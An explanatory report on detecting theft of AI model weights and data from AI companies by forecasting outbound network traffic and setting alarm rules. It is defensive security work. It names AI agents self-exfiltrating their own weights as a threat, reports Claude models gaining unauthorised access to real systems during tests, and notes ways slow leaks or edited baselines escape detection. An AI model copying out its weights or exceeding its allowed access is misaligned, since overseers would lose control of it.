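# Detecting Theft of Model Weights and Data from AI Companies through Network Traffic Anomalies

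## What leaves an AI company's network, and what would a thief take?

Data exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data out of an organisation's control. A thief targeting a company that builds large AI models might want the trained models, the data used to build them, the training software, or research knowledge about which methods work. Almost all of this exists as files on connected computers. A thief can carry a disk out of the building or remember information, but most digital theft involves sending data across a network.

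Security teams forecast outbound traffic from its normal daily or weekly patterns and investigate when the real traffic departs too far from the forecast. Engineers call this network anomaly detection, and vendors have long sold it alongside tools that search traffic for the signatures of known attacks. Its usefulness to an AI company depends heavily on how much data leaves the network legitimately and the size of what a thief wants to steal.

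### What a network meter records

Egress is data leaving a network or a protected part of it. Whether a transfer counts as egress depends on the boundary. A file that moves from a training cluster (a group of machines that work together as one) to an engineer's laptop in the same company is egress from the cluster but not from the company.

Computers send data in small pieces called packets, each carrying the sender's and receiver's addresses. Storing every packet quickly gets expensive, so network equipment usually keeps summaries called flow records. Each flow record covers one connection and lists the two addresses, the type of service, the start and end times, and the number of packets and bytes, but none of the content. The record of a one-gigabyte upload takes up only about a hundred bytes, so a company can afford to keep months of these records. On very busy links, routers often examine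 only a sample of packets, perhaps one in a thousand, and estimate the totals from it. These estimates are accurate for large transfers, but sampling can miss a small connection entirely.

A company can measure outgoing traffic on the server, at the edge of a cluster, or at the edge of the whole company network. Software on the server can tie each connection to the program and user account that opened it, but an intruder who controls the server may also control that software. A gateway at the cluster edge is harder to tamper with from inside the cluster, and a cluster that does one job tends to produce fairly regular traffic. Measuring at the company edge covers machines that nobody thought to monitor, but it combines all the company's traffic, so a terabyte that would double one cluster's traffic for the day might raise the company's total by two percent. A company that rents its computers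 from a cloud provider may have no single edge, and the provider owns some of the measurement points.

Nearly all of this traffic is encrypted, so someone watching the link cannot tell ordinary text from part of a model. They can still see the addresses and timing, and also the volume, because encrypted data is about as long as the original. Encryption therefore removes almost nothing from flow records but makes tools that scan content nearly useless. Some companies decrypt traffic at their own inspection point, but this reduces privacy, takes effort and does not reveal the contents of a file that was encrypted beforehand. Flow records alone also often cannot show whether an address at a large cloud storage service leads to the company's own account or to a stranger's.

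### What goes out on an ordinary day

The traffic peculiar to an AI company is its models' answers. Inference servers, which hold a model's weights and produce its answers, have to send those answers to customers. According to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, providers must therefore let large volumes of data, often hundreds of gigabytes a day, flow in and out of data centres whose servers hold the weights a thief wants.

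Estimates for whole companies are higher and start from counts of words or tokens (fragments of text that average about four characters in English). In February 2024, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company generated about 100 billion words a day, in a post quoted in Interconnects' *People use AI more than you think*. At six bytes a word, that is roughly 0.6 terabytes a day.

Newer figures are far larger. Aubakirova and Midha (2025), in *State of AI*, give about 8.6 trillion tokens a day for OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported nearly 32 billion tokens a minute for Google's equivalent in October 2026, or about 46 trillion a day. At four bytes a token, these come to 34 and 184 terabytes a day. They are harder to use because they include the tokens customers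 send in, and a programming assistant may read a very long file to change one line. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* raises the same objection to an earlier Google total, which mostly reflected computing effort. If one token in ten is output, which is a guess, the two APIs send out roughly 3 and 18 terabytes of text a day.

The number of bytes sent over the network will also differ from the size of the text. Servers usually stream an answer in small pieces, and the metadata around each piece can be larger than the text inside it. Compression has the opposite effect. A single generated video can be larger than thousands of pages of text, so a company that sells video generation has very different outbound traffic from one that sells only a chatbot.

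An AI company's network also carries the traffic that any large technology company has. Backups copy files to a second location, usually on a schedule. Software builds push packaged programs, sometimes gigabytes each, to the machines that will run them. Staff send email attachments, share documents, join video calls and upload code to hosting services, and AI agents now do some of this for them. The company also copies training data and finished models between data centres.

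Serving a model from another company's machines normally means sending the weights there. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, for example, lists Claude Opus 4.6 as available through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. A legitimate transfer can therefore be as large as a theft, and a detector has to tell them apart by the destination, the timing and whether somebody approved the transfer. Companies publicise their token counts but rarely publish the size of their backups, builds or internal copies, so an outsider cannot work out what share of total traffic the model's answers make up.

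### What is worth taking

Model weights are the obvious target for a thief. A 2024 report on securing weights from RAND, an American research organisation, defines them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Their size is the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one, so three trillion parameters take up three terabytes at one byte each and six terabytes at two bytes each. Public estimates for leading models range from about one to ten terabytes. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, written when Claude 2 was current, says Anthropic's weights were in a "terabyte-sized file". By February 2026, Anthropic was describing its weights as "multi-terabyte".

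In an interview about the theft of model weights, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on the subject, cited estimates of $78 million for the computing that trained GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). A thief who has the weights avoids that expense and can run the model for a tiny fraction of it. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and can train the model to stop refusing requests. The estimates are for 2023 models, but the argument does not depend on them.

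Training data can be larger still. Nevo mentioned a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded ten terabytes, which is weak evidence, and a company's total stock of raw data may be well above what any one model used. Size is a poor guide to sensitivity, since a thief could collect much public web text independently but might have no other way to get a small file of licensed material or expert feedback.

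Code and design knowledge are tiny by comparison. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), describes a range from a tuning trick that a person can explain in a few sentences to a complete training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines. At 40 bytes a line, 50,000 lines is two megabytes.

| Item | Approximate size | Basis of the figure |
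|---|---|---|
| Weights of a leading model | 1 to 10 TB | Range of public estimates; "multi-terabyte" in Anthropic's report |
| Training data | More than 10 TB | Rumour about GPT-4, repeated by Nevo in Rodriguez and Harris |
| Training code | A few MB | Line counts from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, at 40 bytes a line |
| A design idea | Under 1 KB | "A few sentences", from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues |
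| Daily traffic, data centres serving a model | Often hundreds of GB | Rinberg and colleagues |
| Daily text output, OpenAI, early 2024 | About 0.6 TB | Altman's word count, in Interconnects |
| Daily text output, OpenAI's API, 2025 | About 3 TB | Token count from Aubakirova and Midha, if a tenth is output |
| Daily text output, Google's API, October 2026 | About 18 TB | Token count from Rijo, if a tenth is output |

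A three-terabyte model is as much data as the answers Google's entire API sends in about four hours, or ten days of traffic from a single site that sends 300 gigabytes a day. The same theft is therefore much easier to see in the site's traffic than in the API's total. A design idea is too small to detect by volume at any point of measurement.

The small size of some secrets matters because they can be as valuable as large ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an idea's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the transformer's attention mechanism, which could have leaked through an overheard phone call. The transformer is the design behind most current language models. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the computers, data and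 engineers to use it.

### Who might take it

The most familiar thief is an outside intruder, such as a criminal group, a competitor's espionage team or a state's intelligence service. An earlier Anthropic policy, quoted in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, also listed hacktivists and terrorist organisations among the attackers the company meant to withstand. Network traffic from an intruder using a stolen password looks like the employee's own, although it may go to destinations the employee has never used.

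An insider already has legitimate access. Nevo illustrated the risk with a company that gives 50 people permission to read the weights and is 98% sure of each. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, which leaves almost a two-in-three chance of a leak. The calculation assumes that each person's loyalty is independent, and the 98% is only illustrative, so it is more useful as a reason to keep the list short than as a forecast. Contractors are also insiders, and so, in effect, are the cloud provider's staff. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in 2026 a few contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, though they took no weights.

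In its February report, Anthropic said it aimed to stop most non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders. It left out of scope states with novel attack methods and "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have persistent access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. These insiders are the staff best placed to take the weights.

AI agents are the newest kind of insider. Companies give them credentials and let them run code for hours at a time, and an agent could in principle copy out data, including its own weights. In its report, Anthropic lists "self-exfiltration" as one of eight routes to catastrophe but considers it unlikely, partly because the odds of detection are high, since employees might notice a job using an unusual amount of bandwidth. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) describes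 three security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a contractor's misconfiguration left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic attributed the behaviour partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models did not steal weights, but the incidents show that operators can't assume an agent will stay inside its intended network.

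### Blocking, detecting and responding

A defence can block a transfer before it happens, detect one that wasn't blocked, or respond to one it has detected. eSecurity Planet reports that Anthropic now blocks outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, so connections need permission in advance. People or software can respond by cutting the connection, disabling an account, or working out what was taken.

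Some controls do more than one of these jobs. Anthropic introduced limits on outbound bandwidth with its stricter security standard in 2025, and its *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the large size of the weights then helps the defender. A cap blocks any transfer faster than the limit. Slower transfers take longer, which gives a detector more activity to notice and more time to respond to it, and unusual bandwidth use can lead the security systems to block the traffic.

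Sending three terabytes takes 40 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, nearly seven hours at 1 gigabit, and almost three days at 100 megabits. An alarm that reaches a person after an hour is too late to stop the fastest of these transfers but leaves plenty of time to stop the slowest. For this reason, Rinberg and colleagues sort thefts by speed, from those that finish before anyone can react to those so slow that the model is out of date by the time the last piece arrives.

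Cutting off suspicious traffic from an inference server also cuts off paying customers, and the security team has to decide whether to do so based on traffic being higher than forecast. A team that has shut down a service because of a badly timed backup will hesitate at the next alarm, so regular false alarms weaken the response to real theft.

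## How is normal outbound traffic forecast?

An alarm that goes off when outbound traffic exceeds a fixed number of gigabytes per hour requires no forecast, but it works poorly on traffic that rises and falls with the working day.

A hypothetical site sends an average of 100 GB an hour, or 2.4 TB a day. Its forecast follows the same smooth wave every day, from a low of 60 GB in the hour starting at 03:00 to a high of 140 GB in the hour starting at 15:00. Actual traffic is usually a little above or below the forecast, and the difference is called the residual. Sigma is the standard deviation of the residuals when nothing is wrong, which is 5 GB at this site.

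A fixed limit has to be above the afternoon peak, say at 155 GB, three sigma higher. The site could then send 150 GB at 03:00, two and a half times its normal traffic for that hour, without an alarm. Lowering the limit to 110 GB would catch that, but ordinary traffic exceeds 110 GB for about ten hours a day. A limit three sigma above a good forecast would be 75 GB at 03:00 and 155 GB at 15:00.

Most real networks also have a weekly cycle. Münz and Carle found low traffic at night and at weekends, and a slight dip on a German public holiday, in flow records from a regional internet provider in autumn 2006 (*Application of Forecasting Techniques and Control Charts for Traffic Anomaly Detection*). An AI company with customers in every time zone probably has a flatter curve, but traffic from its staff should still drop in the evening.

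### Holt-Winters smoothing

Holt-Winters smoothing keeps a running estimate of traffic and corrects it after every measurement. Charles Holt and Peter Winters had developed it by 1960, and *Aberrant Behavior Detection in Time Series for Network Monitoring* (Brutlag, 2000) describes an early use on networks. Jake Brutlag worked at WebTV, where technicians could not watch thousands of graphs and monitoring software mostly offered fixed thresholds. He built the method into RRDtool, open-source software that stores and plots network measurements, and demonstrated it on outgoing traffic between two data centres.

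The method splits traffic into a level, a trend and a seasonal part. Let y(t) be the traffic in time bin t, and m the number of bins in a season: 24 for hourly bins with a daily cycle, or 168 with a weekly one. When a bin closes, the software makes three updates and then forecasts the next bin:

```
level:     L(t) = α × (y(t) − S(t−m)) + (1 − α) × (L(t−1) + T(t−1))
trend:     T(t) = β × (L(t) − L(t−1)) + (1 − β) × T(t−1)
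season:    S(t) = γ × (y(t) − L(t))   + (1 − γ) × S(t−m)
forecast:  F(t+1) = L(t) + T(t) + S(t+1−m)
```

Each update is a weighted average of a value calculated from the latest measurement and the software's earlier estimate. The smoothing constants α, β and γ, which lie between 0 and 1, set the weights. The closer a constant is to 1, the more closely its component follows the newest data.

The level usually has to adapt fastest, so α matters most from hour to hour. The newest n measurements together carry a weight of 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ in the level. With five-minute bins and an α of 0.28, the last 45 minutes carry 95% of the weight. The trend should describe growth over many days, so Brutlag suggests a β of about 0.0024 for five-minute bins, which gives the last day's measurements less than half the weight.

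The constant γ controls how quickly the daily or weekly shape changes. Each seasonal value gets only one update per cycle, so errors in the starting values last a long time. In Brutlag's example, with a daily cycle and γ at 0.1, the initial value still has a weight of 0.39 after ten days, while the newest measurement has a weight of 0.1. With a weekly cycle, the same decline takes ten weeks.

The invented site gives round numbers for a forecast by hand. Suppose that at 10:00 the level is 100 GB, the trend is zero, and the stored seasonal values are +10 for the hour from 10:00 and +20 for the hour from 11:00. The forecast for the first hour is 110 GB, and the site actually sends 116 GB. With α and γ at 0.1 and β at 0.01, the updates are:

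```
level:               0.1 × (116 − 10) + 0.9 × (100 + 0)  = 100.6
trend:               0.01 × (100.6 − 100) + 0.99 × 0     = 0.006
season for 10:00:    0.1 × (116 − 100.6) + 0.9 × 10      = 10.54
forecast for 11:00:  100.6 + 0.006 + 20                  = 120.6
```

If 138 GB then leave between 11:00 and noon, the residual is 17.4 GB, or about 3.5 sigma. Whether that triggers an alarm depends on the alarm rule.

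For hourly data with a weekly cycle, the software needs to store only the level, the trend and 168 seasonal values. Brutlag's version also stores a typical deviation for each time of day, because WebTV's traffic varied widely in the early evening and very little at 1 am. Münz and Carle found that the spread of their residuals also depended on the time of day. At many real sites, a single sigma, like the one used for the invented site, would be too small for the afternoon and too large for the night.

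Modeling the season doesn't always improve the forecast much. Münz and Carle got very similar residuals from Holt-Winters and from plain exponential smoothing, which has a level but no trend or season. They used five-minute bins, and traffic changes so little from one to the next that the last value is already a good forecast. The season matters more with hourly bins. At its steepest, the invented site's wave changes by about 10 GB from one hour to the next, which is two sigma.

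### Decomposition

A security team can also take a few weeks of history and split it all at once into season, trend and remainder. Microsoft Sentinel, a cloud service that collects a company's security logs, has built-in functions for this. An example query published by Microsoft reads 30 days of logs from Palo Alto Networks firewalls, keeps only connections to public internet addresses, and adds up the bytes sent each hour.

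The function behind the query, documented in Microsoft's *series_decompose()*, then works in this order:

1. For each position in the cycle, such as Tuesday at 11:00, it takes the median of all the values at that position. These medians form the seasonal part.
2. It subtracts the seasonal part from the traffic and fits a trend to what is left, either a plain average or a straight line.
3. It adds the seasonal part and the trend to get the baseline, the description of normal traffic against which the company compares new traffic.
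4. It subtracts the baseline from the observed traffic to get the residuals.

Suppose the invented site sent 118, 121, 119, 171 and 122 GB between 11:00 and 12:00 on the last five Tuesdays, and the 171 GB included a model being copied to another data centre. The seasonal part uses the median, 121 GB, which a single legitimate copy barely affects, whereas the mean is 130 GB. Traffic at this site is not growing, so the trend adds almost nothing and the baseline is about 121 GB. The software forecasts future weeks by repeating the seasonal pattern and extending the trend.

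The choice of trend matters more when a company's traffic is growing. Microsoft's *series_decompose_anomalies()* uses the average by default, which leaves steady growth in the residuals. In Microsoft's worked examples, this extra variation hid some of the planted spikes and dips. Fitting a straight line instead revealed all of them, but also produced a few false positives.

The Sentinel query flagged three spikes in a month of data made for a demonstration. One came during the weekend dip, when the total was far above normal for that hour but low for the month as a whole. Microsoft notes that a static threshold could have missed it. Because the data were not real traffic, the results don't show how often the query finds real theft.

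Analysts who prefer Python can use the decomposition described in *Time Series Analysis and Anomalies Visualization*, from the documentation for MSTICPy, an open-source library for security investigations. The default period is 24 bins, so with hourly data it captures a daily cycle but not a weekly one. On a network that is quieter at weekends, the default setting will base its forecast for a Saturday partly on weekday traffic.

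### Curves with holidays and change points

Another approach fits a formula to the whole history. The best-known tool is Facebook's *Prophet*, open-source software that models a series as a sum:

```
y(t) = g(t) + s(t) + h(t) + e(t)
```

Here g is the trend, a line whose slope can change at dates called change points. The seasonal part s is a sum of sine and cosine waves with periods of a day, a week and a year. The term h adds or subtracts an amount on listed holidays, and e is the remainder. The software fits the slopes, waves and holiday amounts to past traffic, and penalises large changes of slope so that the trend does not follow noise.

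One wave is enough to model the invented site's daily cycle. The seasonal part of the forecast is 40 × cos(2π × (hour − 15) / 24). At 11:00 the cosine is 0.5, so the forecast is 100 + 20 = 120 GB. If the day is a public holiday that usually lowers traffic by 15 GB an hour, the forecast drops to 105 GB, and 138 GB is then 33 GB above the forecast. Holt-Winters smoothing doesn't account for holidays, so it would still forecast about 120 GB.

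A company can add its own events, such as a monthly backup, to the holiday list. The software can estimate their usual effect on traffic if they have happened before. Anyone who can edit the list can make a transfer look expected, so the list needs protection.

Facebook recommends *Prophet* for series with strong seasonal effects and several seasons of history. A new data centre has too little history to fit a yearly cycle. Prophet also models sudden jumps poorly, because its change points alter the slope of the trend and not its level, so it has to approximate a jump with a short, steep climb. The project went into maintenance mode with version 1.4.0 in 2026, and its maintainers plan no new features, although version 1.5.0 came out in October.

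### What pretrained models add

All these methods estimate their settings from the series they are forecasting. A pretrained time-series model has instead learned from a huge collection of other series, so it can forecast a new one from its recent values without further training.

*Time-Series Foundation Models for ISP Traffic Forecasting* (Liu, Farkiani and Crowley, 2025) tests IBM's Tiny Time Mixer on 40 weeks of traffic from the Czech academic network. The model has only about a million parameters, and IBM trained it on data from outside networking. It matched or beat neural networks that other researchers had trained on the Czech traffic, and took less than 0.05 seconds per 100 points on a laptop. Further training on the Czech data made a negligible difference, as did labeling weekends and holidays in the input.

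However, *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data* (2025) found that pretrained models did worse than a simple linear model and a naive seasonal forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. It suggests that the spikiness of cloud data is one cause. Pradhan, Bahadori and Amini (2026), in *APEX*, also report that general models transfer poorly to wireless networks, where traffic is bursty and often zero. Their model, which Cisco trained on data from about 4,500 wireless networks, had 18% lower error than Toto, the best general competitor, and 38% lower than SARIMA, a classical statistical method.

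Gou, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Time Series Model Technical Report*, also used monitoring data to train Cisco's general forecaster. More than half of its 300 billion-plus training points came from monitoring computer systems. It did better than the alternatives on that kind of data and about as well on a general benchmark. The type of training data seems to matter more than whether a model is pretrained.

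Detecting theft usually requires forecasting only the next few minutes or hours, and simple methods do well at that range. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (2024) compared several pretrained models with an autoregression, a formula that predicts each value from the few before it. At the shorter forecast lengths, only Toto was significantly better than the autoregression. Newer models may have a larger advantage, but if the invented site's 5 GB of variation is truly random, no forecaster can reduce the error it causes.

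The main gain is convenience, because a company with 100,000 series to watch does not have to fit and tune each one. However, Sentinel's decomposition can already handle thousands of series in seconds, according to Microsoft's *Anomaly detection and forecasting*. Some newer models also give a range with each forecast. *KPI-Aware Multimodal Anomaly Detection for 5G and Open RAN Telemetry* (2026) uses Chronos-2, a pretrained model that forecasts the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of each value. The 50th percentile is the forecast used to calculate residuals, and the distance between the 5th and 95th shows how uncertain that forecast is.

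Pretrained models still need some history from the site itself. The shortest input that Liu and colleagues list for the Tiny Time Mixer is 512 values, or about 21 days of hourly data.

### Bin width, history and grouping

Short time bins give faster warnings but noisier data. If the invented site's hourly variation came from independent five-minute variations, each five-minute bin would average 8.3 GB with a sigma of 1.4 GB, or 17% of the average, compared with 5% for the hour. Daily totals would vary by only 1%. Real variations are partly correlated from one bin to the next, so longer bins reduce the noise less than this. A fast theft of a whole model can also finish before an hourly bin closes.

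Flow records also limit how narrow the time bins can be, because a router may not write the record of a long connection until the connection ends or a timer expires. Münz and Carle used routers with a 150-second timer and chose 300-second bins so that large transfers would distort the counts less. Narrow bins are also often empty. In the Czech data, 78% of the ten-minute bins for whole institutions had no measurement, compared with 22% of the hourly ones.

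The best length of training history depends on the forecasting method. Greis, Ries and Nguyen tested this in *Comparing Prediction Methods in Anomaly Detection*, using hourly security data from POST Luxembourg, a telecoms company, and forecasting the final week of each series. On firewall events, Holt-Winters forecasts were off by 20% on average after one week of training, 9% after three weeks and about 12% after ten. They recommend three to five weeks, since a shorter history shows too little of the weekly pattern and a longer one makes forecasts adapt too slowly to change. With only one test week per series, differences of a few points may be due to chance. The length made little difference to their preferred method, the Kalman filter, which weighs each new measurement by how reliable it seems.

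Those forecasts had a typical error of about 10%, while the average error at the invented site would be around 4%. The comparison is inexact because they were made a week ahead and predicted event counts rather than bytes, but many real sites are probably noisier than the example.

Commercial tools are designed similarly. Sophos' *Outbound network traffic anomalies* describes a cloud security product that learns for 21 days before it shows alerts, then compares actual with expected traffic in 30-minute slots. Three weeks include only three Tuesdays, so one unusual Tuesday can greatly affect the forecast.

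| Source | Bin width | History | One forecast per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brutlag, RRDtool | 5 minutes | Two daily cycles to start, then continuous updates | Network link |
| Microsoft, Sentinel example | 1 hour | 30 days | Firewall vendor |
| Sophos | 30 minutes | 21 days | Account and destination port |
| Greis and colleagues | 1 hour | 3 to 5 weeks recommended | Data source |
| Liu and colleagues | 10 minutes or 1 hour | 512 to 1,536 bins | Institution, subnet or address |

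The last column can matter more than the forecasting method. Suppose 50 similar servers share the invented site's traffic and vary independently, each sending 2 GB an hour with a sigma of 0.7 GB. An extra 10 GB from one server is a two-sigma deviation for the whole site, which often happens by chance, but a 14-sigma deviation for that server. In practice the servers are not independent, because load-balancing software moves customers between them. Forecasting each server separately also gives 50 chances of a false alarm every hour.

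Forecasting by destination separates backups, customer traffic, and copies to a partner's cloud, each of which has its own pattern over time. It doesn't work for destinations that appear only once, because they have no history, so the company needs a different rule for new destinations, such as requiring approval. A site could reasonably run separate forecasts for the whole site, each server, and each large, stable group of destinations.

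### Retraining, launches and new clusters

A forecast goes out of date unless it adapts. In a mailing-list message, *RRD-Implementation of Aberrant Behavior Detection*, an operator posting as ch_cu2 (2006) described a firewall on a fairly quiet network where a bulky new web application changed the traffic. The operator warned that such changes can make carefully tuned Holt-Winters settings outdated.

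But a forecast that adapts quickly also adapts to theft. Suppose an extra 20 GB starts leaving the invented site every hour. With α at 0.1, the residual falls from 20 GB in the first hour to about 10 GB after seven hours and less than 2 GB after a day, although the leak continues at the same rate. Münz and Carle saw this effect in real data, where lasting shifts in traffic appeared in the residuals only as short pulses.

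A decomposition over five weeks adapts to the leak more slowly. If its trend is the default average, its baseline rises after one week by 4 GB, a fifth of the 20 GB leak, which leaves a residual of 16 GB.

Slow adaptation causes false alarms when the change is legitimate. If a product launch permanently adds 40 GB an hour, a 30-day decomposition of the same kind keeps the residual above three sigma for nearly 19 days. With Holt-Winters smoothing at α = 0.1, the residual falls below that level in ten hours. A team can run a fast forecast for sudden bursts and a slow one for lasting changes, and restart the slow one once someone confirms why the traffic rose. Forecasting from customer request counts as well as time would help with launches, because a launch brings more requests and copying a file does not.

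One-off events also need handling before they enter the history. In Brutlag's demonstration, outgoing traffic left its expected range for about two hours on two occasions on 31 May 2000, and he thought the cause might be scheduled downtime earlier that day. Several remedies keep such a day from distorting later forecasts:

- Greis and colleagues replaced missing values and outliers with the average for the same hour in other weeks, which noticeably improved Holt-Winters but did little for the other methods.
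- Münz and Carle suggest pausing updates to the estimate of sigma after an alarm, since one large spike had inflated it and widened the limits.
- Microsoft's *Detect and analyze anomalies using KQL machine learning capabilities in Azure Monitor* excludes the newest, unusual day from the calculation of expected values. When that day was included, the function failed to flag two earlier days that stood out on the chart.

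These remedies are meant for accidents, and an insider who deliberately alters the history is a harder problem.

A new cluster has no traffic history. RRDtool needs two weeks of data for a weekly cycle, one to set the seasonal values and one to set the deviations. Sophos's product takes three weeks. Engineers also move a lot of data while setting up a cluster, so early traffic is a poor guide to normal traffic. The company could scale the daily traffic pattern of a similar cluster to the new one's size, or use a pretrained model once there are enough values. Until it has a forecast, it has to rely on approved destinations and fixed limits.

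## When does a gap between forecast and traffic become an alarm?

In the last hour of the Holt-Winters example, traffic at the invented site was about 3.5 sigma above the forecast. Whether that deserves an alarm depends on how often a gap of that size happens when nothing is wrong, so the usual first step is to divide the residual by sigma, which is 5 GB here:

```
z(t) = (y(t) − F(t)) / sigma
```

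The result is the standardised residual. If the residuals are Gaussian and the hours are independent, ordinary traffic produces a value as high as that hour's about once every five and a half months. Standardising also lets a team apply the same rule to a busy link and a quiet server. Theft adds to outbound traffic, so only high values matter.

### Three alarm rules

The simplest rule raises an alarm when a single value passes a limit:

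```
alarm if z(t) > L
```

Quality engineers call this a Shewhart chart, after Walter Shewhart, who introduced it to American industry in the 1920s. With L at 4, the invented site's alarm goes off when an hour's traffic is more than 20 GB above the forecast. If an extra 25 GB leaves in one hour, z averages 5 but varies randomly, so the alarm goes off in 84% of cases. An extra 2.5 GB every hour adds up to 60 GB a day but raises the average z only to 0.5, so the alarm goes off about once in six months.

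CUSUM, or cumulative sum, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small excesses:

```
C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + z(t) − k)
alarm if C(t) > h
```

The allowance k comes off the total every hour, so in quiet traffic the total keeps falling back to zero. The best allowance is half the size of the shift the team wants to catch, according to Bourazas's (2026) university lecture slides, *Statistical Process Control*. The 2.5 GB leak is half a sigma, so k should be 0.25. The leak then adds an average of 0.25 an hour and triggers an alarm after about 37 hours if the limit h is 10. The one-hour jump of 25 GB adds 4.75, less than half the limit, and the total usually falls back to zero over the next day.

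The third rule is an exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA:

```
E(t) = λ × z(t) + (1 − λ) × E(t−1)
alarm if E(t) > L × √(λ / (2 − λ))
```

The square root is the standard deviation of E in quiet traffic. The weight λ works like α in Holt-Winters smoothing. At λ = 1 the rule matches the single-point threshold, and near 0 it is close to CUSUM. With λ at 0.1 and L at 3, the alarm limit is 0.69. The leak raises the average towards 0.5, and random variation carries it over the limit in about the time CUSUM takes. The one-hour jump adds 0.5 to the average and sets off the alarm in that hour about one time in five.

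A worked example in Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* shows how the two rules combine evidence from successive measurements. The last four of its 16 measurements, in units of sigma, are 2.6, 0.7, 1.1 and 2.0, all below a limit of 3. Over these four, a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5 rises to 2.8, 3.0, 3.6 and then 5.1, which triggers an alarm. An EWMA with λ at 0.25 also passes its limit at the last measurement.

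Both rules work only if the excess traffic stays in the residuals, but a forecast that adapts quickly soon absorbs a steady leak. With Holt-Winters smoothing at α = 0.1, the 2.5 GB leak raises the CUSUM total by less than 1 on average, against a limit of 10. This is probably why Münz and Carle, who used fast-adapting forecasts, found that CUSUM and EWMA did no better than a single-point threshold and raised extra alarms that matched nothing unusual in the flow records. CUSUM can catch a slow leak only if the forecast adapts slowly.

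### False alarms in ideal traffic

Statisticians describe an alarm rule by its average run length, which the statistical software company SAS defines as the expected number of samples before the rule signals. The average run length should be high while traffic is normal and low once something has changed.

A Gaussian value exceeds a single-point threshold of 4 sigma with a probability of 0.0000317, so a detector that checks hourly gives a false alarm on average once in 31,600 hours, or 3.6 years. A 3-sigma threshold gives one every 31 days. A detector that checks every five minutes runs twelve times as many tests, so the 4-sigma threshold then gives a false alarm every 110 days.

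CUSUM totals depend on earlier hours, so they need a different formula. Chen, Yang and Yao (2018), in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, give an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund. In the notation used here it is:

```
d = average z − k
b = h + 1.166
average run length = (exp(−2db) + 2db − 1) / (2d²)
```

With an allowance of 0.25 and a limit of 10, quiet traffic sets off a false alarm about every 2,074 hours on average, or 86 days. The average z in quiet traffic is zero, so d is −0.25, b is 11.166, and the formula gives (265.9 − 5.6 − 1) / 0.125. During the 2.5 GB leak d is +0.25, which gives the 37 hours quoted above. On hourly data, the textbook allowance of 0.5 would give a false alarm every 14 days with a limit of 4, or every 39 days with a limit of 5.

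| Rule | Average time between false alarms | 25 GB extra in one hour | 2.5 GB extra every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point threshold, 4 sigma | 3.6 years | Caught 84% of the time | Alarm after about 6 months |
| EWMA, λ = 0.1, L = 3 | About 70 days | Caught that hour about 20% of the time | Alarm after about 37 hours |
| CUSUM, k = 0.25, h = 10 | 86 days | Caught that hour about 6% of the time | Alarm after about 37 hours |

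A team can run the threshold and the CUSUM together. The combined false alarm rate is at most the sum of the two rates, or about one every 81 days, so adding the threshold to the CUSUM adds almost no false alarms.

Raising the limit reduces false alarms but delays real ones. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) shows that when false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable delay grows only with the logarithm of the average time between them. At the invented site, raising the CUSUM limit from 10 to 15.4 increases the time between false alarms from 86 days to 3.6 years, and the time to detect the 2.5 GB leak from 37 hours to 58. Each tenfold cut in false alarms adds about 18 hours to the delay for this leak, and less than five hours for a leak twice as large, with the allowance adjusted to match.

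Raising the single-point threshold from 4 to 4.5 sigma makes false alarms more than nine times rarer, but it lowers the chance of catching the one-hour jump from 84% to 69%. If the jump is missed and the transfer has finished, later traffic won't reveal it.

### What real traffic does to these figures

Münz and Carle's data show how far real traffic can be from this ideal. Their single-point rule raised an alarm when a five-minute byte count was more than 6 sigma above or below the forecast. With independent Gaussian residuals, such an alarm should occur by chance about once in 4,800 years, but the rule raised 11 in seven weeks. Seven anomalies set off all three kinds of chart. Six of these were large file transfers that were very probably legitimate, and the seventh was three hours of heavy email at night, which looked like the work of spammers or a worm.

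Large transfers give traffic a long upper tail. *Internet Traffic Volumes Are Not Gaussian* (Alasmar, Clegg and colleagues, 2020) examined 232 recordings made over 18 years on academic, commercial and residential networks. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the traffic is Gaussian, fitted the great majority better than the alternatives. For one recording, the researchers used a Gaussian formula to choose a capacity that traffic should exceed 1% of the time, but traffic exceeded it 4.2% of the time. When they used a log-normal model, traffic exceeded the chosen capacity 1.2% of the time.

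Their time bins ran from 5 milliseconds to 5 seconds, and hourly totals may behave better, since adding up many short intervals smooths out some of the bursts. But if the invented site's traffic were log-normal with the same average and sigma, the 4-sigma threshold would give a false alarm about once a year instead of every 3.6 years. For a single one of its 50 servers, it would give one every two weeks, because a single server's traffic varies more relative to its average. Forecasting the logarithm of the traffic removes most of this problem where the log-normal model fits.

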